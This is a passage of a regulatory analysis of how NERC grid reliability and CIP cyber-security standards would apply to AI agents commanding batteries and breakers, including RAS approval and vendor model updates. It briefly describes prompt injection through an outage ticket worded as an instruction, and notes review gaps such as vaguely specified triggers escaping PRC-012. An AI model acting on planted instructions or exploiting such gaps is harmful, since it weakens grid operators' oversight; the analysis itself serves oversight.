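If the operator telephones the plant with an order, that order is an ordinary Operating Instruction. The agent's warning is not a command, and the operator's reasons do not affect the order's validity, so it is binding even if the operator relied on a poor recommendation. Discussions, however, are excluded. If the operator only asks whether the battery "could come down a bit", the plant has no duty to act until an order follows.

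If an operator reads a complete command on screen and approves it, the command comes from operating personnel, even though software composes and transmits the message. The order does not have to be spoken to be valid.

A command's validity depends on what the operator approved. If the operator approved several steps together, they did not command any step that the agent later revised. If the agent sent the command because the operator did not respond in time, there may be no human command at all. A company that wants its orders to bind others under either reading of the standards should be able to match each message to a person's approval of that message.

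**The agent signals the battery directly.** In this case, the original example, the two readings give different answers. In practice, much depends on what receives the signal. If it appears on a screen at the plant, someone there decides whether to follow it. If it goes straight to the battery's controller, the battery changes output before anyone considers whether it was required to.

In the second arrangement, the legal duty still determines whether the battery's operator may block the link. On the company reading, each signal is an Operating Instruction, and a controller that rejects one without a valid exception puts its owner in breach of R3. Even when an exception applies, R4 requires the owner to inform the transmission operator. On the human-commander reading, the owner could turn off the link at any time, subject to any contract between the two companies.

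If an AI agent telephones the plant and gives the order in a synthetic voice that sounds human, the plant's operator can repeat it back and the agent can confirm it. Both sides would have followed the steps in COM-002, yet no operating personnel at the transmission operator would have given a command. The repeat-back would still catch a misheard figure, but it would not put the order before a second trained person at the company that sent it.

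**The agent opens the company's own breaker.** R1 expressly allows a transmission operator to protect its area through "its own actions", and the breaker belongs to the company. The command has no recipient whose duty depends on the definition of Operating Instruction. If the action overloads another line, the company is responsible under its duty to respect limits. If the action causes or could cause an emergency, R8 requires the company to inform its reliability coordinator and the balancing authorities and transmission operators it knows are affected.

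PER-003 is the main obstacle. Certified operators in real-time positions normally perform tasks such as opening a high-voltage breaker. Whether an agent may do this unsupervised depends on whether the footnote treats software as personnel. This route has the firmest basis in R1 but the fewest checks, because the agent's commands reach the equipment without passing through another company's staff or controls.

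### The case that the agent's act is the company's act

The company reading starts from NERC's use of "Transmission Operator" to mean a company. R1 of TOP-001 applies to "each Transmission Operator", and R3 requires the recipient to obey an instruction "issued by its Transmission Operator(s)". A company can act only through people and equipment, and TOP-001 does not generally specify which it must use. If an agent sends an order through the company's official link with the company's permission, the natural conclusion is that the company issued it.

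On this view, "operating personnel" identifies where an order comes from. It distinguishes a command issued at the control desk from, for example, a request by the company's trading staff. The agent acts on behalf of the people at that desk, who decided to run it and remain responsible for real-time operation. Its order is theirs, just as a message they scheduled in advance would be.

The drafting history helps this argument. In 2014 the drafting team dropped an explicit grant of authority because it considered authority inherent in the duty to act. It also dropped the certification rule for delegated tasks, reasoning that the coordinator remained responsible whoever performed them. Someone who accepts both reasons can argue that the standards now hold the company responsible and let it choose how to do the work.

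The battery's operator may also be unable to tell a signal that the transmission operator's staff approved on screen from one that the agent sent alone. If only the first is binding, the battery operator's duty to obey depends on what happened in another company's control room, which it cannot see. When a line is at risk, it would be safer to let a plant rely on any order that arrives over its transmission operator's authenticated link.

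This reading makes the words "by operating personnel" nearly redundant. If every order sent with the company's permission qualifies, the definition could have referred simply to a command by the company. The drafting history also supports this reading less than it seems to. The passage on delegation concerned tasks that one company passed to another, and a separate standard then in force required reliability coordinators to have certified operators on duty around the clock. The team was removing what it saw as duplication, and people were still doing the work.

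The reading may also be too broad. Automatic generation control also sends signals that change the output of power plants. If an authorised machine signal is an Operating Instruction, a plant that receives one every four seconds gets 21,600 a day, and R3 would require it to comply with each one and keep evidence that it did. Computer logs could provide the evidence, but it is hard to believe that the drafters meant every routine adjustment to be an Operating Instruction.

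### The case that an order needs a human commander

The reading that requires a human commander starts with the definition of Operating Instruction. A recipient's duty covers only Operating Instructions, and NERC told FERC that the term "defines the scope of commands that are covered" by the TOP and IRO standards. To fall within that scope, an order must come from operating personnel. Calling an order a command by personnel strains the language when no person wrote or approved that particular order.

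The rules on training, certification and repeat-back also assume that a person is in charge. These safeguards help explain why R3 can be so strict. A plant must obey an order its operators think unwise because a trained person with a wider view of the grid has judged it necessary, and the operators can speak to that person. If no such person were involved, the plant would have the same duty without this justification.

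The principle of fair notice also supports this reading. A company that refuses an Operating Instruction risks a severe violation, so it should be able to tell from the text what it has to obey. The battery's operator could cite the definition and point out that no operating personnel had issued the order. An enforcement body would then have to argue that the definition is broader than it appears.

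But the human-commander reading establishes only that the agent's order does not bind another company. It does not forbid the transmission operator from sending the order or the battery from following it. It also gives little protection when the agent operates the company's own equipment, because R1 does not require "own actions" to come from personnel. In that case, the reading has to rest on PER-003, and it is uncertain whether that standard applies to software.

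It could also delay the response to a real emergency. Suppose the agent correctly finds that the network is one failure away from a cascade and sends the right order with minutes to spare. The plant could ignore the order until a person at the transmission operator noticed and repeated it. Meanwhile, the transmission operator would be failing in its duty under R1, because it chose a way of directing others that did not bind them.

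The wording better supports the human-commander reading on whether a recipient must obey, and the company reading on whether the sender's company is responsible. In the direct-signal case, the transmission operator would therefore be responsible for the effects of its agent's order, even though the battery's operator had no duty under R3 to carry it out. FERC or NERC could take a different view, and a company that refused an agent's signal during an emergency would be taking a considerable risk by relying on two lower-case words.

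The companies at each end of a link can reduce that risk before the agent starts operating. They can agree in writing which messages carry an operator's approval, how the receiving system will recognise them, and whom the plant should call about the others. The battery's owner could also promise by contract to follow signals that nobody approved. That would give the transmission operator a claim against the owner if it ignored one, but it would not make the signal an Operating Instruction, because NERC defines that term.

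## How existing automatic controls were authorised

Regulators and engineers accepted each kind of automatic control for particular reasons, and not all of those reasons apply to AI agents. This matters because the argument that current rules already cover AI agents relies largely on the precedent of relays and other controls that act without human approval.

### Relays and load shedding

A protective relay measures current and voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the readings meet conditions an engineer has set. A short circuit can wreck equipment in a fraction of a second, so nobody could approve the action in time. A relay can open only the breakers wired to it, which limits the harm it can do if it malfunctions or is set incorrectly.

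PRC-005 requires owners to maintain and test their relays every six years, or every twelve if the relay monitors itself and reports its own faults. Under PRC-004, the owner has 120 days after a relay opens a breaker to establish whether the relay operated correctly. If it did not, the owner has 60 days from finding the cause to write a plan for correcting it or explain why no plan is needed.

Owners also have to give people a chance to act. In a joint report on a blackout in the Southwest, FERC and NERC (2012) recommend that relays protecting transformers from overload use the settings in another standard, PRC-023. The relay should let the transformer carry at least 150 percent of its rated load or 115 percent of its highest emergency rating, whichever is greater. They quote FERC's view that relieving such overloads manually is "best left to system operators".

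Load shedding at low frequency also uses relays, which measure frequency locally at many substations and each disconnect a block of customers when it falls to a set level. PRC-006 makes planning coordinators, the companies that study the grid years ahead, responsible for designing these programmes. They must simulate shortages of up to 25 percent of demand and repeat the assessment at least every five years. The action is drastic, but planners know beforehand roughly how much demand each step will disconnect.

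### Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control (AGC) works from a single number, the area control error (ACE). Leaving out a small correction for metering errors, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that represents how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency. AGC raises the output of the area's generators when ACE is negative, which means the area is short of power, and lowers it when ACE is positive.

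Suppose the 150 MW order switches the battery from discharging to charging when the area is exactly on schedule and B is −50. Frequency across the interconnection falls by 0.006 hertz. Governors on the area's own generators respond by supplying 3 MW more, so the area's exports fall by 147 MW. ACE is then −147 − 3, or −150 MW, which matches the amount the battery removed. AGC spreads that amount over other generators in the area.

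The formula does not account for individual lines, so AGC could raise output at a plant that feeds the line the agent was trying to relieve. AGC is acceptable partly because it does only one job, while operators and other software handle line limits.

BAL-005 requires a balancing authority to collect the data for calculating area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds, and to notify its reliability coordinator if it cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 consecutive minutes. Neither the current glossary entry for automatic generation control (AGC) nor the older one in NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) requires a person to approve each adjustment.

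### Market dispatch

In regions with organised power markets, software sends generators new output targets about every five minutes. It solves an optimisation problem. If generator i produces pᵢ megawatts at a cost of cᵢ per megawatt-hour, the software chooses the outputs that

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = demand and flow on each line ≤ its limit.

Further constraints cover how fast each plant can change output and how much spare capacity the system needs. The grid operator files the market's rules with FERC in a tariff, so the authority for these targets comes mainly from the tariff rather than the reliability standards.

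Market dispatch is the closest precedent for an AI agent because engineers don't write its commands in advance. They specify the problem in full, and the software solves it. An auditor with the same data can then run it again and check the result. An auditor can't check an agent this way if the agent decides for itself what counts as a problem.

Dispatch software also has to account for other automatic controls. RTO Insider's *remedial action scheme (RAS)*, a list of trade-press reports, records that the California grid operator's board approved modelling generator outages and Remedial Action Schemes in its day-ahead and real-time markets. When the software chooses plant outputs, it can then account for what a scheme would do if a line failed.

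### Remedial Action Schemes and PRC-012

A Remedial Action Scheme (RAS) detects predetermined grid conditions and takes corrective action beyond isolating faulty equipment. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of the standard PRC-012-2, gives the example of a power plant connected by two lines, neither of which can carry its full output alone. The scheme monitors both lines and cuts the plant's output if either goes out of service.

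FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved the standard in September 2017. A supporting statement by FERC (2017) describes how it consolidated earlier standards and set up a single review programme for the whole continent. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2*, companies had 36 months to prepare, and the standard took effect in January 2021. It sets these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
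|---|---|---|
| Submit data on a new or modified scheme | Owner | Before it enters service |
| Review the scheme and respond in writing | Reliability coordinator | Four months, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve any reliability issues and obtain approval | Owner | Before it enters service |
| Re-evaluate the scheme against the grid | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation or failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
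| Submit a corrective action plan for any deficiency | Owner | Six months |
| Test how the scheme functions | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for a limited-impact scheme |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every twelve months |

The owner's submission has to list the conditions the scheme will respond to and the actions it will take. It also includes technical studies, the detection logic and its settings, and a description of how the owner will test the scheme. The owner must show that the scheme does not interact badly with other schemes or protection systems.

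The submission must also show that the grid would remain stable, without cascading outages, overloaded equipment or unacceptable voltages, if any single component malfunctioned and triggered the scheme by mistake. It must also show that the grid would still perform as the planning standards require if a component failed when the scheme was needed. A scheme is exempt from both requirements if the reliability coordinator finds that it has "limited impact", meaning that neither a mistaken operation nor a failure to operate could contribute to cascading outages or instability.

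NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. If a coordinator such as the California grid operator built an AI agent that issued commands, it could lose that independence by reviewing its own software.

After a scheme operates, the owner must help determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused any harm. If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner must carry out its corrective plan and report any changes to the timetable. The standard sets no overall deadline for completing the plan.

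A "functional modification" sends a scheme back through review. The term covers changes to the conditions the scheme monitors, its actions, its level of redundancy, or its logic "beyond correcting existing errors". Changing a threshold is generally exempt. For example, an owner can lower the combined line flow that arms a scheme from 500 MW to 450 MW without new approval if nothing else changes.

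### The 2011 blackout

On September 8, 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona went out of service. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid should have survived that loss, but within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California had lost power. FERC and NERC found that automatic schemes had made the blackout much worse.

The line had been carrying power west towards San Diego. When it tripped, some of that power moved onto the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a California utility, and loaded two of its transformers to 130 percent of their normal rating. The utility had set their overload relays to trip at 127 percent, so both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds, leaving operators almost no time to act.

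As more equipment tripped, power flowed into San Diego through five lines from the north. An automatic scheme on the S Line then disconnected more than 400 MW of generation that San Diego was relying on. San Diego drew more power over the five northern lines, until a separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant opened all five at once. The plant's turbines accelerated, and their control systems shut down both units.

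Load shedding could not stop frequency in the area from collapsing. Relays disconnected up to 75 percent of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds of the separation, but generators also tripped and some load-shedding relays in Mexico operated incorrectly.

The S Line scheme operated exactly as its settings required, but it did not need to, because the transformer it was meant to protect from overload was carrying only 38 percent of its normal rating. In the inquiry's simulations, only the Imperial Irrigation District would have lost power if the scheme had tripped the line and left the generation running. The utilities had also fixed the problems that originally justified the scheme by adding a transformer and changing other equipment.

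Southern California Edison owned the separation scheme and had never studied its effect on the wider grid. The company had classified the scheme as a "safety net" for extreme events and believed this exempted it from study. The western regional body's definition of a RAS excluded both safety nets and local schemes such as the one on the S Line, although NERC's definition covered them. According to *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023), neither the reliability coordinator nor the California grid operator knew the separation scheme existed.

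FERC and NERC found that the scheme could black out the area if it operated by mistake when San Diego's demand exceeded 3,500 MW, as it had for 851 hours in 2010. Southern California Edison later agreed to pay a $650,000 civil penalty over the blackout, according to Energy Policy Update's *FERC settles 3rd Southwest blackout case* (2014).

Fixed schemes did harm because the grid had changed around them. An AI agent that studied the grid afresh each time might have noticed that the transformer was not overloaded, but it would have needed good data. The Imperial Irrigation District could see only one or two points beyond its own network, and its transformers' impedance (resistance to current) differed by a factor of two between two regional computer models. That difference alone produced an error of about 16 percent in the transformers' estimated loading.

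### Six conditions for accepting automation

The accepted controls vary in speed and reach, but they are trusted mostly because they meet six conditions. Engineers set the triggers in advance, limit what the control can do, and make it respond the same way in the same circumstances. The design is reviewed before the control enters service, the control is tested, and an identified owner is responsible for it.

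The controls meet these conditions to different degrees. The equations in market dispatch determine the targets it will send, but nobody lists those targets in advance. A reliability coordinator must approve a RAS, while owners generally choose their own relay settings within the standards.

The table applies the conditions to two kinds of AI. A fixed trained controller is a model, often a neural network, that stops learning before it enters service. It turns a fixed list of measurements into a fixed type of output. A language-model agent chooses its tools and next steps as it goes.

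| Condition | Fixed trained controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined triggers | Partly: engineers choose the inputs, but training shapes the trigger | No, unless separate software decides when it may act |
| Bounded action | Yes, if its outputs have fixed limits | Yes, if controls outside the model enforce limits |
| Repeatable behaviour | Yes, for identical inputs and software | Not reliably |
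| Prior review | Possible, though the logic is hard to inspect | Possible for its limits, much harder for its choices |
| Testing | Possible, but it needs many more cases than a relay | Possible for set tasks, never for every situation |
| Responsible owner | Yes | Yes, if the owner controls changes to the model |

Protection engineers already use trained models for narrow tasks. When one phase of a three-phase line trips, the other phases can keep an electric arc burning at the fault, and reclosing the breaker before the arc goes out will fail. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network already in use that detects when the arc has gone out. A reviewer can judge such a network on one well-defined question, whether it detects this correctly.

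A trained controller can behave repeatably and still be unpredictable in new situations. Hu and colleagues say that conventional relays at least fail "predictably", while learned methods tend to do poorly on fault patterns absent from their training. Real faults to train on are scarce. China's State Grid recorded about 2,000 faults in a year on some 620,000 kilometres of line, or roughly one for every 310 kilometres. Simulations can supply more examples, but the models they use are also incomplete. After the 2011 blackout, the region's standard models could not reproduce San Diego's collapse until investigators added details from the event.

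A highly accurate learning method may also be less reliable than existing relays. Hu and colleagues estimate that a protection method with a 99.9 percent success rate would still make dozens of errors a day if companies used it throughout a major grid. They recommend running a new system in monitoring mode so that engineers can compare its decisions with those of the existing protection before it controls anything. Learning methods have improved since 2023, but the improvements do not supply more records of real faults.

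A controller that keeps learning in service is harder to approve than a fixed one. Each update changes the controller's logic, so it would probably count as a functional modification under PRC-012. The exemption for threshold changes would rarely apply, because retraining can shift many thresholds at once and alter how the controller combines its inputs.

A language-model agent can behave differently even when its owner has changed nothing. An operator's note may alter its decisions, and many models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same data can lead to different commands. Reducing that randomness makes testing easier but does not show how the agent will respond to situations the tests did not cover.

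An agent can still meet the condition on bounded action if separate software checks every command and blocks the unsafe ones. The model then only proposes commands, as Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out in *Assured Autonomy* (2026). A reviewer can concentrate on the checker, which can be ordinary software with written rules.

### Does grid practice already supply the right discipline?

Grid engineers plan for equipment to fail. The N-1 criterion requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one line or generator, and PRC-012 requires an evaluation of what would happen if part of a remedial action scheme malfunctioned. Supporters of the existing rules can argue that AI should be treated the same way, because nobody has to prove that an agent will always choose well if the grid can survive its worst choice.

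Dai and colleagues reach a similar position from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. They argue that an autonomous system needs more structure as it gains freedom: hard limits, tests against worst-case conditions, continuous monitoring and a fallback. Grid companies already use all of these. The legal history also gives some support. First and Faugust, FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, find that over two decades FERC has accepted new methods when they improved reliability and FERC could still oversee the results.

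An agent is harder to study than a simple remedial action scheme (RAS) because it can fail in many more ways. A simple RAS can act when it should not or fail to act when it should, and in both cases planners know which action to study. An agent that can switch 20 devices on or off can produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, not counting differences in the order or timing of its commands. Planners cannot study all of these as thoroughly as they study one fixed action.

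Strict limits on the agent make the problem manageable. If the agent can control only the 150 MW battery, planners can study sudden moves to full charge and full discharge under the most stressful grid conditions. These two extremes are usually enough to check for line overloads, because flows change roughly in proportion to the battery's output. Planners would also need a limit on how often the agent can change the output, since repeated swings could disturb voltage or frequency even if each command were safe on its own.

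Planning for single failures also works best when failures are independent. Ten companies using the same model could receive the same bad recommendation during the same storm. Installing a second copy of the model as a backup would not solve this because, as Hu and colleagues point out, identical copies do not make software more reliable. The fallback should work differently from the model, for example by holding the battery at its last approved output while a conventional scheme protects the line.

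Grid practice therefore offers a sound method for agents with tight limits, but companies still have to apply it. The industry had planned for single failures for decades, yet the owner of the 2011 separation scheme never put the scheme through the studies.

### Could the battery agent be approved as a RAS?

Using AI does not by itself rule out approval. NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014), the drafting team's explanation of the current definition, says that a scheme's hardware or platform does not determine whether it is a RAS. An automatic function in an ordinary control system becomes part of a RAS if it detects predetermined conditions and takes corrective action. The definition excludes AGC, as a traditional generator control, and automatic sequences that only a System Operator can start. The second exclusion would cover many level 2 systems.

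A level 3 version of the battery agent could qualify if engineers named the two lines and set both the flow at which it acts and its 50 MW limit. The drafting team says that a similar scheme, which reduces power on a direct-current link after a failure to avoid overloading other equipment, is part of a RAS. A trained controller could even calculate the size of the cut, provided the owner could show that any amount within the limit was safe.

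The agent in the original example is different because it identified the threatened line and chose the remedy itself. Its owner could argue that "the loss of one line would overload another" is a predetermined condition, even if nobody listed the lines. The definition mentions system conditions as well as failures, so it does not matter that the agent acted before a line failed.

The drafting history supports the opposite reading. The old definition covered "abnormal or predetermined" conditions, and the 2014 team removed "abnormal" to make the definition clearer and narrower. The team also excluded certain voltage controls because they serve "general application to all System conditions" instead of responding to predetermined ones. An agent that searches the whole network for any problem looks more like those voltage controls than like a scheme with a specified trigger.

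Even on the owner's broader reading, the application to approve the battery agent in its original form would probably fail. The owner would have to list the conditions and actions, provide studies of them, and show what a malfunction could do. The owner could not complete those parts of the submission for an agent that chooses its own triggers and remedies.

A checker that blocked any command outside a fixed list of conditions and permitted actions would make approval more plausible. But it could not issue a command that the agent failed to send. If the grid depended on the agent to relieve an overload, the owner would still have to show what would happen if the agent did nothing.

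It is also unclear who would apply. PRC-012 places the owner's duties on transmission owners, generator owners and distribution providers that own all or part of a scheme. If the scheme included the battery's controls, the battery's owner would share those duties. A transmission operator that runs other companies' lines might own the agent without being an applicant under the standard.

PRC-012 requires approval only for schemes that meet the definition of a RAS, and it does not prohibit other automatic controls. An agent outside the definition could therefore go into service without review under PRC-012, though the transmission operator would still have to respect line limits and staffing rules. Because the definition uses the word "predetermined", the less precisely a company specifies when its agent will act, the easier it becomes to argue that the agent needs no review. In 2011, two schemes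 also escaped review, in their case because of a regional classification.

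## What the cyber security standards cover and what they miss

An agent that doesn't need approval as a Remedial Action Scheme may still fall under the CIP standards, NERC's cyber and physical security rules. Whether these standards apply to a computer depends on the harm it could do to the grid, so a company cannot avoid them by leaving its agent's triggers vague.

On March 19, 2026, FERC approved three sets of changes to these standards. It updated eleven of them so that companies can securely use virtual machines, software versions of a computer that share physical hardware. It added password and intrusion-detection rules for low-impact systems, the lowest of three security classes. It also approved CIP-002-8, the standard that sorts systems into those classes, with a revised definition of "control center".

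Most of these changes are not yet mandatory. Companies must follow the eleven standards from the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after FERC's rule took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says the rule took effect on May 26, 2026, which makes the deadline July 1, 2028. (The article gives the deadline as April 1, 2028, but that is less than 24 months after the effective date.) Companies may adopt the new versions early, and the first opportunity came in late November 2026, so an investigator should ask which version a company follows.

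### The 15-minute test

The CIP standards start from the Cyber Asset, a programmable electronic device together with its hardware, software and data. Under NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), a device is a bulk electric system (BES) Cyber Asset if losing, degrading or misusing it would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that reliable grid operation depends on. Companies group these assets into BES Cyber Systems, and most of the requirements apply to those groups.

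The definition covers misuse as well as failure, so a company cannot exclude its agent by showing that the grid runs well with the agent switched off. It also cannot argue that a second battery could replace the one the agent disrupts, because the definition rules out considering the redundancy of the affected equipment.

**The agent's server.** The server in the battery example very probably meets the test, because it can move 150 MW in seconds. A server that can command several plants is an even clearer case. Systems at levels 3 and 4, which act without approval, will usually qualify if they command equipment in the bulk electric system.

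Whether an advisory system could cause harm within 15 minutes depends on what it does. California's overnight review of outage requests affects the next day's operations, so its failure would be unlikely to cause harm that quickly. A tool that filters alarms during an emergency could do harm much sooner by hiding an important one. Like these tools, the alarm system that failed in 2003 sent no commands to equipment.

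A model stored on the server is part of the server's software or data, so the company does not classify it separately. The new definitions keep this approach and treat an application container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run) as software of the physical or virtual machine it runs on.

The server may send grid data to a vendor's cloud-hosted model and turn the reply into a command. Someone who misused the vendor's machines could then harm the grid within 15 minutes, so the definition appears to cover those machines. But cloud providers move work between machines, so the utility may be unable to say which devices it is supposed to protect.

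The utility could argue that the standards cover only its own server, because that server sends the command. This argument is persuasive if the server blocks every command outside fixed limits, since a corrupted reply from the model then cannot cause much harm, but weak if the server passes on whatever command the model outputs.

### Why the cloud fits badly

In *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, Alrich argues that the term "Cyber Asset" stops being useful once cloud customers cannot track devices, and that "BES Cyber System", which depends on it, cannot apply in the cloud either. NERC (2024) likewise says in a project request that some uses of the cloud cannot comply because the standards rely on physical assets.

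The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment in the virtualization rule, but in March FERC treated the request as outside the scope of the proceeding.

NERC has a separate project on cloud services. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026), from WECC, the regional body for the western grid, says the drafting team spent early 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards but gave up because too many standards would have to change. The team now proposes a new series that companies could follow instead. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls this "100-series" a parallel and more flexible model.

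The draft keeps the 15-minute idea but applies it to services as well as devices. Alrich supports that choice but warns that the draft's new term depends on two undefined terms, "cyber service" and "system". For an AI agent, those definitions could determine whether the utility has to protect the vendor's model, the connection to it, or both.

Mejia's *Grid Transformation* lists requirements in CIP-011 and CIP-004 that already apply to BES Cyber System Information held in the cloud. This is information that someone could use to gain access to a control system or threaten its security, such as collections of network addresses. If an agent sends a cloud model the addresses of the utility's control computers, the utility must protect that data. A message containing only line flows and battery output may fall outside the definition.

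### Impact ratings and control centers without people

CIP-002 rates each system as high, medium or low impact. High- and medium-impact systems must meet the full set of security rules, while low-impact systems must meet a shorter list in CIP-003.

The rating depends partly on the control center a system serves. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2024) explains a points system in CIP-002-8 for control centers that run transmission lines. A line scores 250 points at 100 to 199 kilovolts, 700 at 200 to 299, and 1,300 at 300 to 499. A total above 6,000 generally makes the center's systems medium impact. The systems are high impact if the center runs lines at substations of 500 kilovolts or more.

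If the agent's owner controls twelve 138-kilovolt lines and five 230-kilovolt lines, the total is 12 × 250 + 5 × 700 = 6,500. The agent's server is then medium impact unless the owner qualifies for an exclusion for networks that mainly serve local customers. With two fewer 230-kilovolt lines, the total would be 5,100, and the server could be low impact. The battery's own controls would probably be low impact in either case, because the main criterion for generating plants starts at 1,500 MW. Security can therefore be much stricter at the agent's server than at the battery.

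The revised definition of "control center" matters most for a site run by software with nobody on duty. The definition, printed in NERC's *Response to Comments* (2024), has two parts. The older part still requires operating personnel and applies to reliability coordinators, balancing authorities, transmission operators and generator operators. The new part covers a transmission owner's facilities if they can control transmission equipment at two or more locations through SCADA, grid companies' remote-control system.

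**An unstaffed site can therefore be a control center if it belongs to a transmission owner.** The drafting team confirmed that the new part applies "with or without the existence of operating personnel". For the other four kinds of company, an unstaffed site does not qualify by itself, but it can be covered as the "associated data center" of a staffed control room.

FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) says the change should clear up confusion between control and authority. Some transmission owners had believed they had no control center because they lacked authority to operate the grid. NERC's team chose the word "capability" because an attacker who reaches the SCADA system can operate equipment whether or not the equipment's owner has the authority to do so. Under the operating standards, by contrast, a recipient's duty to obey an instruction depends on who issued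 it.

Under the older part of the definition, a company could face fewer requirements if it removed its staff. Suppose a generator operator has an AI agent in a server hall running batteries at six sites, with nobody on duty. The hall would not count as a control center, although a staffed room doing the same work would. Its computers could still be BES Cyber Assets, but the company would not have to rate them as part of a control center. CIP-012 might also not apply to the hall's data links, because it protects only communications between control centers.

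### Access rules for people and for software

CIP-004 requires companies to train people, confirm their identity and check seven years of criminal history before giving them access to the more important systems. These requirements don't make sense for an agent, which has no identity documents or criminal record. The standard does apply to employees who administer the agent and to vendor engineers who can log in to its server.

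The CIP access requirements do not apply to everyone who can influence the agent. An engineer who trains the model at the vendor's office may never need access to the utility's systems. A power plant employee who has no access to the control system, as CIP defines access, can write an outage ticket that the agent later reads. If the ticket contains text worded as an instruction, the agent may follow it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

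CIP-005 governs electronic access from outside. Its strictest rules cover Interactive Remote Access, which must pass through a controlled gateway and use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code. Both the current definition of Interactive Remote Access and its replacement cover access "by a person" and exclude "system-to-system process communication", so an agent that connects without a person is normally outside these rules.

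The case for that exclusion is weaker when an engineer at home tells an agent to log in and open a breaker, because a person has started the session and the agent is arguably just the tool. If the engineer instead gives the agent a general goal and it connects hours later in response to an overload, the connection looks like system-to-system communication. A company could avoid the argument by requiring both kinds of connection to go through the same gateway.

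Other parts of CIP-005 cover the agent's connection whether or not a person starts it. The company must control traffic into the protected network. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) describes the new test as permitting "only needed routable communications". A firewall rule can limit the agent to one battery's controller, which limits the damage it can do. However, it does not block mistaken orders to that controller. If a vendor connects remotely, the company must be able to detect and disconnect the session, even if no person is using it.

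Under CIP-007, the company must keep an inventory of generic accounts and identify the people authorised to use shared ones, which should reveal the agent's account. It must also log successful and failed logins. But an agent that logs in once and sends one command a minute would issue 1,440 commands in a day, and CIP-007 might require a record of only the login. The control system's command log is therefore better evidence of what the agent did.

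### Exceptions and low-impact sites

Some AI products may be unable to meet a particular security requirement. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, told FERC that some emerging technologies cannot fully meet certain CIP requirements. A company in this position currently needs approval for a "technical feasibility exception". The new standards let the company decide for itself that a requirement exceeds its system's capability, and they extend exceptions to six requirements that had none.

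FERC accepted the change but ordered NERC to set clear criteria for exceptions, require companies to report each one, and specify that they must use another safeguard instead. NERC must also publish an annual report to FERC that lists the types of system involved. The first report is due a year after the standards become mandatory, so regulators may have to wait until mid-2029 to learn from it whether companies are claiming exceptions for AI systems.

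Low-impact sites have fewer protections. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes CIP-003-9's controls on vendor remote access, which took effect on April 1, 2026. CIP-003-11 will add remote user authentication, protection for login details and intrusion detection. The rule approving it, FERC (2026), is aimed at a coordinated attack on many small sites. An AI agent with valid access to many sites could also command them all at once by mistake, and none of these controls would flag it as an intruder.

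### When a vendor updates the model

CIP-010 governs changes to control computers. Under the version in force, a company must record a baseline of each system's operating system, installed software and version numbers, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise any change from this baseline and check that the change has not weakened the security controls.

A model update can change an agent's decisions without changing anything on that list:

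| Change | Effect on the recorded baseline | Does CIP-010-4 require authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor installs a new numbered version of the agent | New version number | Yes |
| Engineer replaces the model file inside the same version | None, unless the company lists the file as software | Unclear |
| Staff rewrite the agent's standing instructions | Usually none | Probably not |
| Model keeps learning while in service | Usually none | Probably not |
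| Cloud vendor puts a new model behind the same connection | None on the utility's computers | Probably not |

The second row is unclear because a model file can count as software or as data. The file determines what the program does, which favours calling it software. But it contains mostly numbers that another program reads, and the baseline does not list data. To be safe, a company can record the file as custom software along with its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

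Even when an update is authorised, the security check may not test how it changes the agent's orders. Suppose the old model ordered the battery to charge when it expected a line to reach 100 percent of its limit, and the new one does so at 95 percent. The firewall and passwords work as before, so the update passes the check, but the agent will send orders that it would not have sent the previous week. PRC-012 requires a new review when the owner changes the logic of a Remedial Action Scheme, but no equivalent review applies to an agent outside that definition.

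The replacement, CIP-010-5, makes the baseline optional. NERC explains that companies will be able to authorise changes to certain security controls in advance, for example so that virtual machines install patches automatically when they start. This suits systems that change often. But NERC's explanation still concerns security controls, so the new approach offers no obvious way to catch an update that changes only how the agent makes decisions.

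CIP-013 requires companies to manage the risk from suppliers of high- and medium-impact systems. A company's purchasing plans must cover matters such as notice of security incidents, disclosure of known weaknesses, and checks that software is genuine and unaltered. A model trained on bad data could pass the software checks, because the file is the one the vendor meant to send.

The utility can ask for more in the contract. The most useful terms would fix the model version, require notice before any change, and give the utility time to test the new model on a standard set of grid situations. Without a fixed version, a utility that uses a cloud model may not know when to repeat its tests.

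### What NERC's Roadmap says about AI and the cloud

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), published in January, reviews whether the CIP standards are keeping up with new threats. It ranks attacks on AI tools 21st out of 22 risks. Companies had ranked them 18th in a July 2025 survey, according to a presentation by Texas RE (2026).

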